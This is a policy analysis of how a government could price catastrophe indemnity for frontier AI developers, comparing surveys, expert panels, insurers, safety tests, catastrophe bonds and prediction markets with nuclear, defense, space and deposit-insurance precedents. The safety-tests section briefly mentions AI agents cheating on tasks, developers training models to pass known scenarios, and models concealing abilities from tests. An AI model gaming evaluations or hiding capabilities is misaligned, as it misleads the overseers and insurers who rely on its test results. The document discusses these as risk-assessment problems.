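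Trout's alternative is to ignore a developer's answer when calculating that developer's individual fee. A low answer then saves it nothing, but a high one still raises its rivals' fees. Trout counts this as a strength because each developer has a reason to answer high, even though they would all be better off if they all answered low. But this also gives each developer a reason to exaggerate. In the example, a false "above" would cost the four rivals a total of about $300 million. If a developer values a dollar of its rivals' costs at 10 cents, the lie is worth $30 million to it, and a payout of about $90 million per point would deter it. That is much less than $250 million, so combining the two remedies works better than using either alone.

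But the agency would then set each developer's fee without input from the respondent that knows the developer best. If a developer knows that its risk is 2 percent and everyone else thinks it is 0.5 percent, its fee is $2.5 billion when it should be $10 billion. A developer that has privately made its model safer would be overcharged until outsiders heard about the improvement and believed it. Developers would therefore have a reason to publish good news, but an equally strong reason to hide bad news. Yet Trout had justified BTS as a way to get private information from the companies the government insures.

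Filling the survey with independent experts has a similar drawback, because the agency then gains almost nothing from the developers' honesty. Trout wants the experts to be the vast majority so that every respondent can expect most of the others to be honest, which the equilibrium requires. In the example, experts hold 95 of the 100 places. If only the five developers know that the risk is 2 percent, and all five say so, the average rises only from 0.5 to 0.575 percent and the fee from $2.5 billion to less than $2.9 billion.

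Independent experts are also hard to find in a small field. Many of the people who understand frontier AI have worked for a developer, own its shares or depend on it for access. Some of the rest want to slow AI down and would welcome a high fee. Lehmann notes that advisers who care about the decision behave differently from the indifferent respondents in these elicitation models, and need different incentives.

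### Collusion

If all five developers agree to answer "below" when they believe otherwise, each fee falls by $375 million. The payout that deters one developer from lying alone does not make this agreement unprofitable. The agency would have to pay about $1.26 billion per point to do that.

Trout would fine colluders heavily, which should discourage explicit deals. But the five companies could all report low risk without a deal, because they all know that low reports reduce their fees, and their answers would look the same if they were sincerely optimistic. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing at random which reports to compare, after all of them are in, and sending an outside expert to investigate suspicious patterns. The random choice stops respondents from profiting by matching each other's reports, but they would still gain from a lower fee. The outside expert would have to know the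 true risk, and the agency is running the survey because nobody knows it.

Trout would also bar participants from polling experts shortly before the official survey. If everyone already knows that 30 percent will answer "above", everyone predicts 30 percent, both answers score zero, and an honest answer scores no higher than a dishonest one. His ban does not cover polls by anyone else, and AI researchers take part in large published surveys about AI risk. The program's own fee schedule would cause the same problem, because it has to be public and each year's fees would show roughly how respondents had answered. When opinion changes slowly, last year's fees are a good guide to this year's answers.

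Trout's last remedy is to reward whistleblowers. An employee might reveal a deal between companies, or an internal memo with a risk estimate of 2 percent when the company reported less than 1 percent in the survey. The rewards Trout proposes are modest, however, and may not persuade an employee whose shares would lose value. Managers can also avoid writing down an honest estimate, and Trout does not specify who would answer on a company's behalf. Still, investigators can check memos, test results and incident logs, and an agency with the power to demand those records would not have to wait for an employee to leak them.

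## Could agencies, expert panels, insurers or markets set the premium instead?

If developers gain too much from low estimates to set their own premiums, a government agency, a panel of experts, private insurers or investors would have to estimate the risk instead. The fair premium is the size of the loss multiplied by its yearly probability, so they would need to estimate both. For the treasury's $490 billion share of the running example, a probability of 1 in 1,000 makes the premium $490 million, and a probability of 1 in 100 makes it $4.9 billion. Outsiders can estimate the size of the loss reasonably well, so most of the difficulty is in estimating its probability.

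### Government agencies

The US Treasury already collects loss estimates for hypothetical disasters. It backs private terrorism insurance, and a 2015 law requires it to collect data from participating insurers. The first collection, in 2016, was voluntary (Insurance Journal, 2016). Since 2017 insurers have had to respond unless they earn less than $10 million from the relevant kinds of policy. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), who want to copy the exercise for AI, put the response rate at 90 percent or more and spending on the whole terrorism program at $4 million to $7 million a year.

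The exercise, known as the data call, starts when officials at the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office write a detailed attack scenario. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes a new scenario for each year of the exercise. Each insurer then estimates what it would owe on its policies, how much of that it would bear itself and how much the government would pay. A private data company pools the answers and passes anonymous totals to the Treasury, which compares them with similar estimates from state regulators.

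The scenarios are specific enough for insurers to calculate losses. One specified the street corner in Atlanta where a car bomb laced with radioactive cesium explodes, the weight of the explosive and the wind direction. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and blow it up over several data centers in Virginia, while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. Insurers get the crash coordinates and an assumption that the cloud service returns within 168 hours. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants with a large release of radiation, produced losses of more than $240 billion, about half the losses in the running example.

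Carpenter and colleagues would have officials write AI scenarios in the same way. Their best argument is that insurers already know much of what they would need, because a blackout or an epidemic costs roughly the same whether or not an AI model helped cause it. Carpenter and colleagues concede that AI catastrophes could spread much further than an attack on one city, and that one disaster might set off others. They answer that nobody will know how far the method can be extended until someone tries it, and a trial at this price is hard to object to.

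The totals from a trial would understate the damage, though, because the data call adds up only what insurers would owe. An insurer whose policies exclude AI could truthfully report a loss of zero, and many insurers are now adding such exclusions. Officials would have to ask insurers what the damage would cost them if their policies covered it, and find another way to count the losses of people with no insurance.

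The data call also collects losses but not probabilities. The Treasury doesn't need probabilities because it charges insurers nothing in advance for its terrorism guarantee, but an agency would need them to set a developer's premium. A loss of $500 billion could imply a premium of $49 million or $4.9 billion, depending on its probability. The responses also don't distinguish one developer from another, because the insurers who provide them can't see inside any laboratory.

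*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which one team writes a catastrophe scenario and a separate group of underwriters, the people who price policies for insurers, estimates how often it would happen and what it would cost. The agency publishes the scenario and the estimates, updates its running total and orders another scenario. In one sample scenario, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 riders on the New York subway.

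Leaving aside slow, gradual harms, the total is the sum over all scenarios of estimated frequency, λ, times average loss, *ξ*:

expected yearly loss = λ₁*ξ*₁ + λ₂*ξ*₂ + …

For the attack and the pandemic in the earlier fee example, the sum is $350 million. An analyst who counts only disasters that have already happened gets zero. An analyst with a 50 percent chance of thinking of each scenario unprompted gets $175 million on average.

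The paper calls this shortfall a bias, but it measures the bias against the underwriters' own estimate, not the true risk. If the underwriters wildly exaggerated the pandemic, the analyst who ignored it would be even more biased by the model's measure. The paper does consider mistakes, but it assumes that underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, and it notes that without an actual catastrophe there is "no reality check". If all the underwriters err in the same direction, perhaps because they have read the same scenario, more rounds won't cancel the error.

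Keeping the two groups apart is meant to limit exaggeration, because underwriters can give a lurid story a very low probability. That works if underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme, which is an assumption of the model. It is also unclear exactly what they would be pricing. An attack on particular subway lines on a particular February morning has a probability close to zero, but the agency needs the probability of the whole class of attacks that the story represents. The vivid details help with estimating the damage but not with estimating that probability.

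### Expert panels

An expert panel can estimate the probability of a loss directly, using published test results, research and whatever developers disclose. An agency can then multiply the panel's pooled estimate by the size of the loss to get the expected loss. Paying panel members according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method, might encourage them to answer honestly, but they could still all make the same mistake.

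Experts disagree, for example, about when artificial general intelligence will arrive, meaning AI that at least matches people at almost all mental tasks. Trout and colleagues wrote in July that there was no consensus, though a growing number of experts expected it by the end of this decade and some much sooner.

Such dates can change a premium greatly. Suppose the $500 billion attack becomes possible only after AI reaches the milestone, and then has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. A panel would set the premium at $98 million if it gave the milestone a 2 percent chance of arriving before next year's cover begins, and at $2.45 billion if it gave it a 50 percent chance.

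Panelists may also share blind spots. *Dark Speculation* warns that people who invent scenarios may favour events like those they have already seen or imagined, and risks that their own field understands best. People who estimate probabilities could have the same bias. A panel of mostly computer scientists might worry too much about hacking and too little about epidemics, and averaging their answers would not correct that.

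An agency could give more weight to panelists with good records on questions that resolve within a year or two. But those questions would mostly be about things like revenue and test scores. Someone who correctly predicted that models would get much better at mathematics may have no special insight into whether anyone will use a model to attack a power grid, or whether the grid's operators will stop the attack. A panelist who underestimates AI's abilities will probably underestimate some dangers, such as automated hacking, but could also underestimate the defences that the same models make possible.

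### Insurers

Nuclear insurers have priced a rare catastrophe for decades with hardly any losses to learn from. They study how an accident could happen and inspect each plant for weaknesses that would allow it. Trout describes how American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only this industry, employs its own nuclear engineers. Their inspections produce an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's premium. The factor correlates with the nuclear regulator's reports and with the industry's own, mostly private, safety index. This is reassuring because it shows that different inspectors notice the same things, but it doesn't show that those things cause accidents.

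Better evidence comes from a 1981 study that used premiums to infer how likely insurers thought an accident was. If an insurer charges $250,000 a year for $100 million of cover, it must think the chance of a full payout in any year is not much above 1 in 400, or it would expect to lose money. The study found that insurers were assuming serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 reactor-years. The government's best-known estimate, from 1975, was once in 20,000. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate closer to the truth.

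The insurers, who had money at stake, did strikingly better, but the comparison slightly overstates their success. Premiums also cover expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers' real estimate was probably lower than 1 in 400. The study appeared two years after the accident at Three Mile Island, while the 1975 estimate was made before it. The insurers were also pricing only the first layer of the damage. Adjusted for inflation, the maximum cover from American Nuclear Insurers is not much larger than it was in 1957.

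Insurers do much worse with dangers they haven't thought of. Before September 11, 2001, they typically included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra cost, even after earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. After the 2001 attacks, the price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Trout argues that just getting insurers to consider a danger improves their pricing, however uncertain the models. This is probably the best reason for an AI data call, regardless of how much it reveals about probabilities.

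For AI, Trout reports from conversations with insurers that a few might cover a frontier developer's catastrophic risks up to a few hundred million dollars, at 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit a year. He expects no offers much beyond $500 million. At the same rates, the $490 billion layer would cost $29 billion to $49 billion a year, which could be nearly everything the developer in the example is worth. That layer should cost far less per dollar of coverage, because most accidents would never reach it. But insurers have no reason to calculate the lower rate, because they wouldn't sell the coverage.

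### Safety tests as a substitute for claims

Trout and colleagues propose that AI insurers replace missing claims data with tests. Their pricing formula, slightly condensed, is

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin)

Performance tests run a system through realistic tasks to estimate the probability of a failure. In red teaming, testers try to break the system to find out how bad a failure could be. Exposure is how much the customer uses the system. The adjustments cover the system's design and safeguards, the industry that uses it, and the chance that one fault hits many customers at once.

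Suppose an AI agent sends a payment to the wrong account in 2 of every 10,000 test transactions, and each mistake costs $500. A company that makes a million payments a year should expect 200 mistakes, costing $100,000 in total. With a 20 percent profit margin and no adjustments, the premium is $125,000. Unlike a table of old claims, the test measures the system the customer is using now.

Testers can't feasibly run a model enough times to measure a very small chance of catastrophe. If people use a model a billion times a year and the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the chance per use is one in a trillion. Testers would need about three trillion runs without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident that the rate was no higher than one in a trillion, even if a test could reproduce the conditions in which one would happen. So an insurer has to rely on milder misbehaviour that tests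 can detect, and hope that it correlates with the severe kind.

Suppose testers run AI agents through 25 scenarios and measure how often they cheat on their tasks. One developer's model cheats in 1 percent of runs and another's in 60 percent. If premiums were proportional to the cheating rate, the second developer would pay 60 times as much as the first.

But the scores alone would give little reason to think the second model was 60 times as likely to cause a catastrophe. Cheating may be a fair warning sign for loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its developer never intended, but it is a poor one for misuse, because an attacker wants a capable model that follows instructions. Trout and colleagues make the related point that Anthropic's Mythos changed the risks everyone else faced through its hacking ability, not through any flaw in the model. An insurer would at least have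 to score dangerous abilities and the safeguards around them separately from honesty. *Dark Speculation* notes that tests can also miss abilities a model conceals.

Cyber insurance shows how long it can take to connect a safety measure with fewer losses. In a comment to the Treasury in May, FDD (2026) complained that few cybersecurity controls have empirical support, even though insurers have years of claims to study. Trout and colleagues are more hopeful, citing a German survey in which cyber losses at insured businesses grew by around 70 percent over four years, while losses across the economy grew by 250 percent. But careful businesses may be more likely to buy insurance, so that comparison can't show whether the insurers' requirements worked, and nobody could make even that comparison for AI catastrophes.

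If a score determined a large premium, developers would also have an incentive to train their models to pass the 25 known scenarios, which is cheaper than making the models safe. The testers would therefore have to keep changing the scenarios and keep the new ones secret. Tests are still worth using because they can distinguish a developer that guards its model well from one that doesn't, which neither a data call nor a panel of outsiders does reliably. But tests only rank developers, so some other method has to set how much more the lowest-ranked developer pays than the highest-ranked.

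### Markets

A catastrophe bond lets investors act as insurers. In Reti and Weil's version, a developer sets up a separate company that issues the bond and holds the investors' money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which is in effect its premium. If a defined AI disaster happens, some or all of the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose it.

Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year. Investors demand more than their expected loss, and Reti and Weil add four to six times that loss because the risk is new and hard to model. The coupon is then

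2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support roughly $350 million to $500 million in bonds. By one estimate, the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

The bonds might still be useful to a government as a source of prices. Suppose a bond sells with a coupon of 12 percent. If investors added six times their expected loss, they expect to lose 1.7 percent a year. If they added only twice their expected loss, as on some existing catastrophe bonds, they expect to lose 4 percent. That range is much narrower than the fiftyfold gap between the two estimates for nuclear reactors. Reti and Weil add that a bond nobody would buy at a plausible price would also be informative, since it might mean that the risk is higher than developers assume. But the lack of buyers might equally mean that investors did not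 know how to judge the risk.

Trout and colleagues doubt that bonds would reveal much. The product is complicated and investors know far less than the developers, so someone must still do an expensive risk assessment before a bond can sell. Bonds are also costly because they tie up enough cash to pay the whole claim, and they supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover. Weil is an author of both proposals, although the AIUC report notes that its authors don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

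Court-awarded damages would be an accurate trigger for the bond's payment, but waiting for them could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to a certain amount of resources, would release money quickly but might not correspond to real harm. The bond could also pay when AI losses across the whole industry pass a set total, but its price would then be a poor measure of any one developer's risk. With any of these triggers, investors in a $500 million bond could lose everything in a disaster a thousandth the size of the one the treasury is worried about, so the bond's price would mostly reflect the risk of those smaller disasters.

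Prediction markets avoid the need to raise cash for victims. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 5 cents suggests a probability of about 5 percent. Trout thinks these markets might help a government set premiums, but only after a lot more work.

The market price is nearly useless for very unlikely events. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a catastrophe happens this year trades at 1 cent, and a trader is sure that the real chance is 1 in 10,000. To bet against it, the trader must set aside 99 cents to earn 1 cent, a return of about 1 percent. If government bonds pay 4 percent and the exchange pays no interest on deposits, the trader will buy bonds instead. The price then stays at 1 cent, so the government can't use it to tell a risk of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000.

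The worst outcomes distort prices further. Nobody could ever collect on a contract that pays out on human extinction, so its price should be close to zero whatever the risk. Prices can also overstate the risk of a survivable catastrophe. Reti and Weil point out that a disaster big enough to trigger their bonds would probably also bring down AI shares. Investors demand extra compensation for losses that come when the rest of their portfolio is falling, so the price implies a higher probability of disaster than they believe.

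A developer could also trade in the market that sets its premium. Pushing the contract's price down by a tenth of a cent would save the developer in the example $490 million, which could cover large losses on the trades.

### When estimates differ a hundredfold

Suppose the agency ends up with two estimates of the yearly risk, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and has no reason to trust one more than the other. The premium for the $490 billion layer depends heavily on how it combines them:

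| Method | Probability used | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|
| Lower estimate | 0.01% | $49 million |
| Geometric mean | 0.1% | $490 million |
| Ordinary average | 0.505% | $2.47 billion |
| Higher estimate | 1% | $4.9 billion |

If each of the two estimates is equally likely to be right, a premium based on their geometric mean (the square root of the two probabilities multiplied together) would be too low. The geometric mean is ten times one estimate and a tenth of the other, which gives a premium of $490 million a year. The treasury should expect to pay the ordinary average, $2.47 billion a year, leaving taxpayers about $2 billion short. A median can do even worse. If 60 experts on a panel of 100 choose the lower figure and 40 the higher, the median gives a premium of $49 million, while the average gives almost $2 billion.

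The ordinary average, by contrast, gives extreme answers too much influence. On the same panel, a single answer of 50 percent adds about $2.4 billion to the premium. The agency would need to cap individual answers, and to set the cap before seeing them, because the choice of cap could affect the premium more than most of the answers below it.

Even 70 years without a catastrophe wouldn't settle the disagreement. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely should then still give the higher one a one-in-three chance of being right.

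Breaking the estimates into steps is more promising, and is similar to how nuclear engineers estimate the risk of accidents. Both experts might put the chance that a capable group attempts the attack in a given year at 50 percent. The pessimist thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model gives the attackers decisive help, and a 10 percent chance that the defences then fail, which makes the annual risk 1 in 100. The optimist puts those chances at 2 percent and 1 percent, which makes it 1 in 10,000. A good test of how much the model helps attackers could settle the middle step, and the experts would then disagree by a factor of ten instead of a hundred.

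The agency could also use tests to adjust each developer's premium around its figure. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers vary their premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineering reports. A discount of that size would save a developer $20 million a year if the agency uses the lower estimate, and nearly $1 billion if it uses the average. An agency that uses too low a probability therefore undercharges every developer and gives the safest ones little reward for being safe.

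## What do governments already promise contractors in defense, nuclear power and space?

Since the 1950s the United States has promised to pay for certain disasters that private companies might cause, and it has rarely tried to estimate what those promises are worth. Military contractors can get coverage with no dollar limit, free of charge. Reactor operators once paid a small fee for coverage with a dollar limit. Rocket companies must buy insurance in an amount set for each launch, and the government offers more coverage above that amount at no charge.

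### Defense contractors

Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets federal agencies depart from ordinary contracting rules to support national defense. Under this law, an agency can indemnify a contractor against risks that the contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear". Only the head of the agency can approve this, regardless of the amount.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook, sets the terms in a standard clause, *52.250-1 Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984). The clause covers claims by outsiders and the contractor's employees for death, injury and property damage. It also covers damage to the contractor's and the government's property, but not lost profits. Private insurance pays first, and the contractor bears its own deductible. If the contractor later reduces its insurance, the government does not make up the difference.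 The clause sets no dollar limit and no fee.

The exclusion for bad behaviour is narrow. It applies only to willful misconduct or lack of good faith by the people who run the company, a whole plant or a major operation, so a reckless engineer doesn't trigger it. Even if a chief executive triggers it, the contractor loses cover only for damage to its own property and for the government's claims against it, and the government still pays outsiders' claims. If the developer in the running example had supplied its model under such a contract and its chief executive had hidden a dangerous test result, the government would owe the victims as much as if the company had been honest.

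The government would also struggle to recover what it pays. Someone who pays another person's claim can usually take over that person's right to sue (subrogation), but the clause appears to include such claims in the indemnity. These terms help victims, who don't have to worry about the contractor's motives, but they weaken deterrence.

In return, the government gets control over the claims. The contractor must report them promptly and hand over its papers. The government may run the defense or settle, and it pays only after the agency head finds the amount just and reasonable. These terms don't make the contractor more careful before harm occurs. Other parts of the contract may, but the indemnity doesn't depend on them.

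The Army used the law in 1998 to indemnify the maker of the anthrax vaccine it gave to troops. In 2003 it indemnified KBR, which was repairing Iraqi oil facilities. Soldiers who had guarded a water plant there sued the company over exposure to a toxic chemical, and in 2012 an Oregon jury awarded 12 of them $85 million. An appeals court overturned the verdict because the Oregon court had no jurisdiction over the company, so the government never had to pay the award. Public totals of what the government has paid under the law are hard to find.

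Charging defense contractors a premium for indemnification would achieve little, because the government is their customer and they would add the premium to their prices. An AI developer that earns most of its money from private customers couldn't pass the premium back to the government so easily. The lack of a premium in defense contracts is therefore a poor reason not to charge AI developers one.

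### The original nuclear indemnity and its fee

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when utilities were unwilling to build reactors because a single accident could ruin them. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the original terms. Insurers pooled $60 million of cover, four times the most they had ever offered another American industry. The government indemnified the operator for the next $500 million, and the Act capped liability at $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 dollars.

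In return, operators paid $30 a year for each thousand kilowatts of a reactor's thermal capacity, which is the heat it produces. That rate still applies to small reactors, and NRC's *§ 140.7 Fees* lowers it in steps to $6 as the federal layer shrinks. For a large reactor with a capacity of 3 million kilowatts, the fee for the full $500 million was

3,000 × $30 = $90,000 a year

The government would break even on that if it expected to pay the full $500 million about once every 5,600 years. The same calculation can be applied to other nuclear cover. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the private figure, which is the average 2025 premium for a site with one reactor.

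| Cover of about $500 million | Yearly price | Break-even odds of a full payout |
|---|---|---|
| Private layer, site with one large reactor | $1.1 million | 1 in 455 |
| Original federal layer, large reactor | $90,000 | 1 in 5,600 |
| Federal layer, small reactor of 250,000 kilowatts | $7,500 | 1 in 67,000 |
| Federal layer, university reactor of 1,000 kilowatts | $100 (the minimum) | 1 in 5 million |

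Some of the gap between the first two rows makes sense, since private insurers pay claims first and so pay more often. A university reactor also holds far less radioactive material than a power plant. But the fee depends only on the reactor's power, so an operator pays nothing extra for a site near a city.

The NRC does take location into account, but only when it decides how much private insurance a small reactor needs. According to eCFR's *Title 10* (2026), the amount *x* is

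*x* = *B* × *P*

A reactor's required private cover is $185 per thermal kilowatt of capacity, multiplied by a population factor between 1 and 2, with a minimum of $4.5 million and a maximum of $74 million. Officials calculate the population factor by dividing the population of each nearby community by the square of its distance from the reactor and adding up the results. A reactor of 250,000 thermal kilowatts in an unpopulated area therefore needs about $46 million of private cover. In a densely populated area the formula gives $92.5 million, which the maximum reduces to $74 million. The federal fee is $7,500 in both places, because officials did not use this rough measure of potential harm to price the government's own coverage.

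### How the industry replaced the government

In 1965 Congress made the federal indemnity shrink by a dollar for every dollar of private insurance above $60 million. In 1975 it required operators of large reactors to promise to pay up to $5 million per reactor after any accident that exhausted the private insurance, a charge known as a retrospective premium. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, those promises came to $400 million. With $160 million of private insurance, the total reached the old $560 million limit and the federal indemnity fell to zero.

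The sums have grown since then. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance, and after an accident each large reactor can owe up to $158 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) counts 95 reactors in the pool, which brings the two layers to $15.5 billion. A 5 percent surcharge can raise that to about $16.3 billion. No reactor has to pay more than $24.7 million in a year, so the pool could collect about $2.3 billion annually and would need more than six years to collect the full amount.

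For large reactors, the government's commitment above these layers is weaker than Trout and colleagues suggest when they use the law as a model for AI. Liability is capped at the amount the industry's layers provide, and beyond that Congress has promised only to review the accident and "take whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate". The law doesn't specify where the money would come from. This leaves an implicit guarantee above the liability cap, the arrangement that an explicit indemnity for AI is supposed to improve on.

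Congress could face large costs after a nuclear accident. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage from the Fukushima accident at more than $200 billion, while the Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion. The liability limit for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion. Arceneaux and colleagues also collected operators' estimates of the worst accident at each of five American plants. The costliest, at the Fermi plant in Michigan, would cause $56.8 billion in offsite economic damage, with a yearly probability of 0.00072 percent, or about 1 in 139,000.

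Those two numbers give a price for the unwritten promise. About $40.5 billion of the damage would exceed the industry's layers of coverage, so the expected cost above those layers from that one kind of accident is about $290,000 a year. Operators of large reactors pay the NRC a fee of $100, or $1,000 if they use financial statements to show that they could pay their retrospective premiums. Collecting the $100 costs the NRC about $45. A risk-priced charge would be hundreds of times higher, though still trivial for a power company. It would be much larger if the estimated probability were too low, and insurers have historically assumed that serious reactor accidents were far more likely than official estimates suggested.

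The promise has cost nothing so far, because no accident at a commercial reactor has exhausted the private insurance. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million, including legal expenses, and from 1957 to the end of 2018 they paid about $522 million on all nuclear claims. This record is reassuring about ordinary accidents, but it is little evidence of the risk of an accident expected once in many thousands of reactor-years.

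The public obtained concessions from nuclear operators. After a severe release of radiation, operators give up most of their legal defenses, so victims need to prove only their injury, its cost and its cause. An AI indemnity could require developers to do the same, which would remove the doubts about negligence and defects in the $500 billion example. The NRC can suspend the license of an operator that lets its insurance lapse. If an operator doesn't pay its retrospective premium, the NRC can pay it instead, take a lien on the company's property and eventually shut the reactor.

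The safety rules that come with the license probably prevent more accidents than any of these financial terms. Arceneaux and colleagues concede that an operator has little financial reason to try harder to prevent a huge release than a small one, because it may owe the same amount either way.

### The nuclear contractors who kept their indemnity

The Energy Department hires companies to run its nuclear weapons plants and laboratories. Their federal indemnity grew while the one for power companies was disappearing. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 108-218* puts the weapons contractors' original limit at $500 million. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) explains that Congress raised the limit to $9.43 billion in 1988 and made the indemnity compulsory in every contract with a risk of a nuclear accident. The limit is now $16.6 billion. The government pays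 from the first dollar, and the fee schedule for reactor operators doesn't apply to these contractors.

To restore some discipline, the 1988 law allowed the department to fine contractors for breaking its nuclear safety rules. Directors and employees who knowingly and willfully break the rules can also face criminal penalties. Fines on nonprofit contractors, such as universities, can't exceed the fees they earn under the contract in a year.

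The government has paid out under this indemnity. Dow Chemical and then Rockwell ran the Rocky Flats plant near Denver, which made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. In 1990 neighbours sued over contamination of their land, and in 2016 the two companies settled for $375 million, which the Energy Department covered. Rockwell had pleaded guilty in 1992 to environmental crimes at the plant and paid an $18.5 million fine itself, about a twentieth of what taxpayers later paid to settle the neighbours' suit.

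The department argues that the indemnity supports safe practices, costs little and has no adequate substitute. It has an interest in that conclusion because it needs contractors to run its plants. Still, fines have one advantage over a premium based on expected loss, because an inspector can penalize a contractor for an unlocked door or a falsified log without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

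### Rocket launches

Commercial space launch is the closest existing case of a government estimating the loss from each dangerous activity separately. A 1988 law split responsibility for claims by outsiders into three layers. The launch company buys insurance up to the maximum probable loss that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates for its launch. The government may pay the next $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, roughly $4 billion today. The company is responsible for anything above that.

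The maximum probable loss is the largest loss with at least a 1-in-10-million chance of happening. The FAA considers the rocket, its path and the people underneath it, and estimates how many casualties an accident at that cut-off would cause. It then puts a dollar value on those casualties and adds an amount for property damage. With ten casualties at $3 million each, the company would need $30 million of insurance before property damage. The company never needs more than $500 million of insurance, or more than the world's insurers will sell at a reasonable cost. A separate calculation covers government property, with a cut-off of 1 in 100,000 and a ceiling of $100 million.

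The company pays nothing for the federal layer. That sounds like a subsidy, but if the FAA's estimate is right, the subsidy is tiny. The chance of a claim reaching the government is then no more than about 1 in 10 million, and the government's share can't exceed about $4 billion. The fair premium would be at most

$4 billion / 10 million = $400 a launch

If the real chance were 1 in 10,000, the fair premium could be as high as $400,000. Nearly all the value of the federal promise therefore depends on whether the estimate is right.

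GAO, Congress's auditor, questioned the method in 2012. The FAA had valued each casualty at $3 million since 1988, without adjusting for inflation or rising medical costs. It also estimated property damage as a flat percentage of casualty costs, without looking at what stood under the flight path. An estimate that is too low exposes the government to smaller accidents than Congress intended, while one that is too high makes companies buy insurance they don't need. Congress ordered a review in 2015, and GAO reported in 2018 that the FAA still hadn't done everything the law required.

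The government has never had to pay a large claim, so nobody has been able to check the estimates against one. Congress would have to appropriate the money after an accident, and it has authorised the scheme only for limited periods, with repeated renewals. Willful misconduct by the company voids the federal layer. In exchange for its promise, the government gets proof of insurance before each launch, and the companies involved agree not to sue one another over their own losses.

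The FAA's method would not work for a frontier model. In the running example, a $500 billion loss has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, which is 10,000 times the FAA's cut-off for a launch. The maximum probable loss would be at least $500 billion, so the $500 million ceiling on required insurance would apply. Insurers would pay $500 million, the government about $4 billion and the developer its entire $50 billion. Victims would bear the other $445.5 billion, almost as much as they would without the scheme.

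Officials could keep the FAA's separate calculation for each launch and drop the rest of its approach. An agency that estimated the loss from each new model could use the estimate to set a premium for the federal layer, which the FAA doesn't do. But a cut-off such as the maximum probable loss isn't enough to set a premium, because two launches can have the same cut-off even if the worst accident would cost $50 million in one case and $5 billion in the other. The premium has to reflect all the possible losses beyond the cut-off, where the estimates are least reliable.

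### Could these laws already cover AI?

Public Law 85-804 has the widest reach. Its standard clause covers any risk the contract defines as unusually hazardous and is not limited to physical dangers such as explosives. An agency head could apparently indemnify a company that supplies a frontier model for military use.

The cover would apply only to harm from the risk named in the contract. It would not protect the developer if an attacker used the version of the model that anyone can buy. If spies stole the model from a military network and used it to attack a power grid, coverage would depend on how the contract described the risk. Because the cover would have no dollar limit, that wording could determine who owed $500 billion.

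Two narrower laws might also apply. One, reproduced in OpenJurist's *10 USC 2354*, allows the military to indemnify research contractors, but only for harm arising from "the direct performance of the contract", so it would fit an accident during testing better than one after release. The other, the SAFETY Act of 2002, encourages companies to sell anti-terrorism technology. Schwabe's *FAR Part 50* (2025), a law firm's copy of the rewritten purchasing rules, links the defense indemnity to any product that the Department of Homeland Security has designated, or could designate, under that act. Designation caps the seller's liability at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. An AI system that screens for attacks might qualify, but victims would then face a cap on what they could recover from the seller, without a government indemnity to cover their claims.

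Nuclear law may already cover AI developers who are held liable for a nuclear accident. As Arceneaux and colleagues explain, Price-Anderson coverage for a power plant extends to anyone legally liable for an accident there, whatever their connection to the plant. The NRC counts sabotage as a covered cause. If someone used a frontier model to sabotage a reactor and a court held the developer liable for the radiation damage, the plant's insurers and the other reactor operators would apparently pay, up to the usual limit, even though the developer had contributed nothing. Losses from the resulting blackout wouldn't be covered, because the law applies only to nuclear damage. An AI company working on an Energy Department nuclear contract could have similar protection, up to $16.6 billion.

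No agency appears to have publicly granted any of these indemnities for a frontier model in 2025 or 2026, and no developer appears to have publicly requested one. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the terms of many defense contracts never become public. If an agency did grant one under the 1958 law, the developer would probably pay nothing for it, since the standard clause doesn't provide for a premium.

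## Has charging banks by risk worked for deposit insurance?

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors, up to a legal limit, when their bank fails, and it funds this with premiums from banks. Since 1993 it has based those premiums on each bank's risk, whereas the United States has never charged defense contractors or rocket companies by risk for a federal guarantee. The FDIC's record shows how well a public insurer can price risk when it has plenty of data, and whether companies become safer when safety lowers their premiums.

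### From one price to many

For nearly 60 years, the FDIC charged every bank the same rate, originally 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits, so careful banks subsidized reckless ones (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020, *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC*). After a wave of bank failures in the 1980s drained the insurance fund, Congress ordered the FDIC in 1991 to charge by risk.

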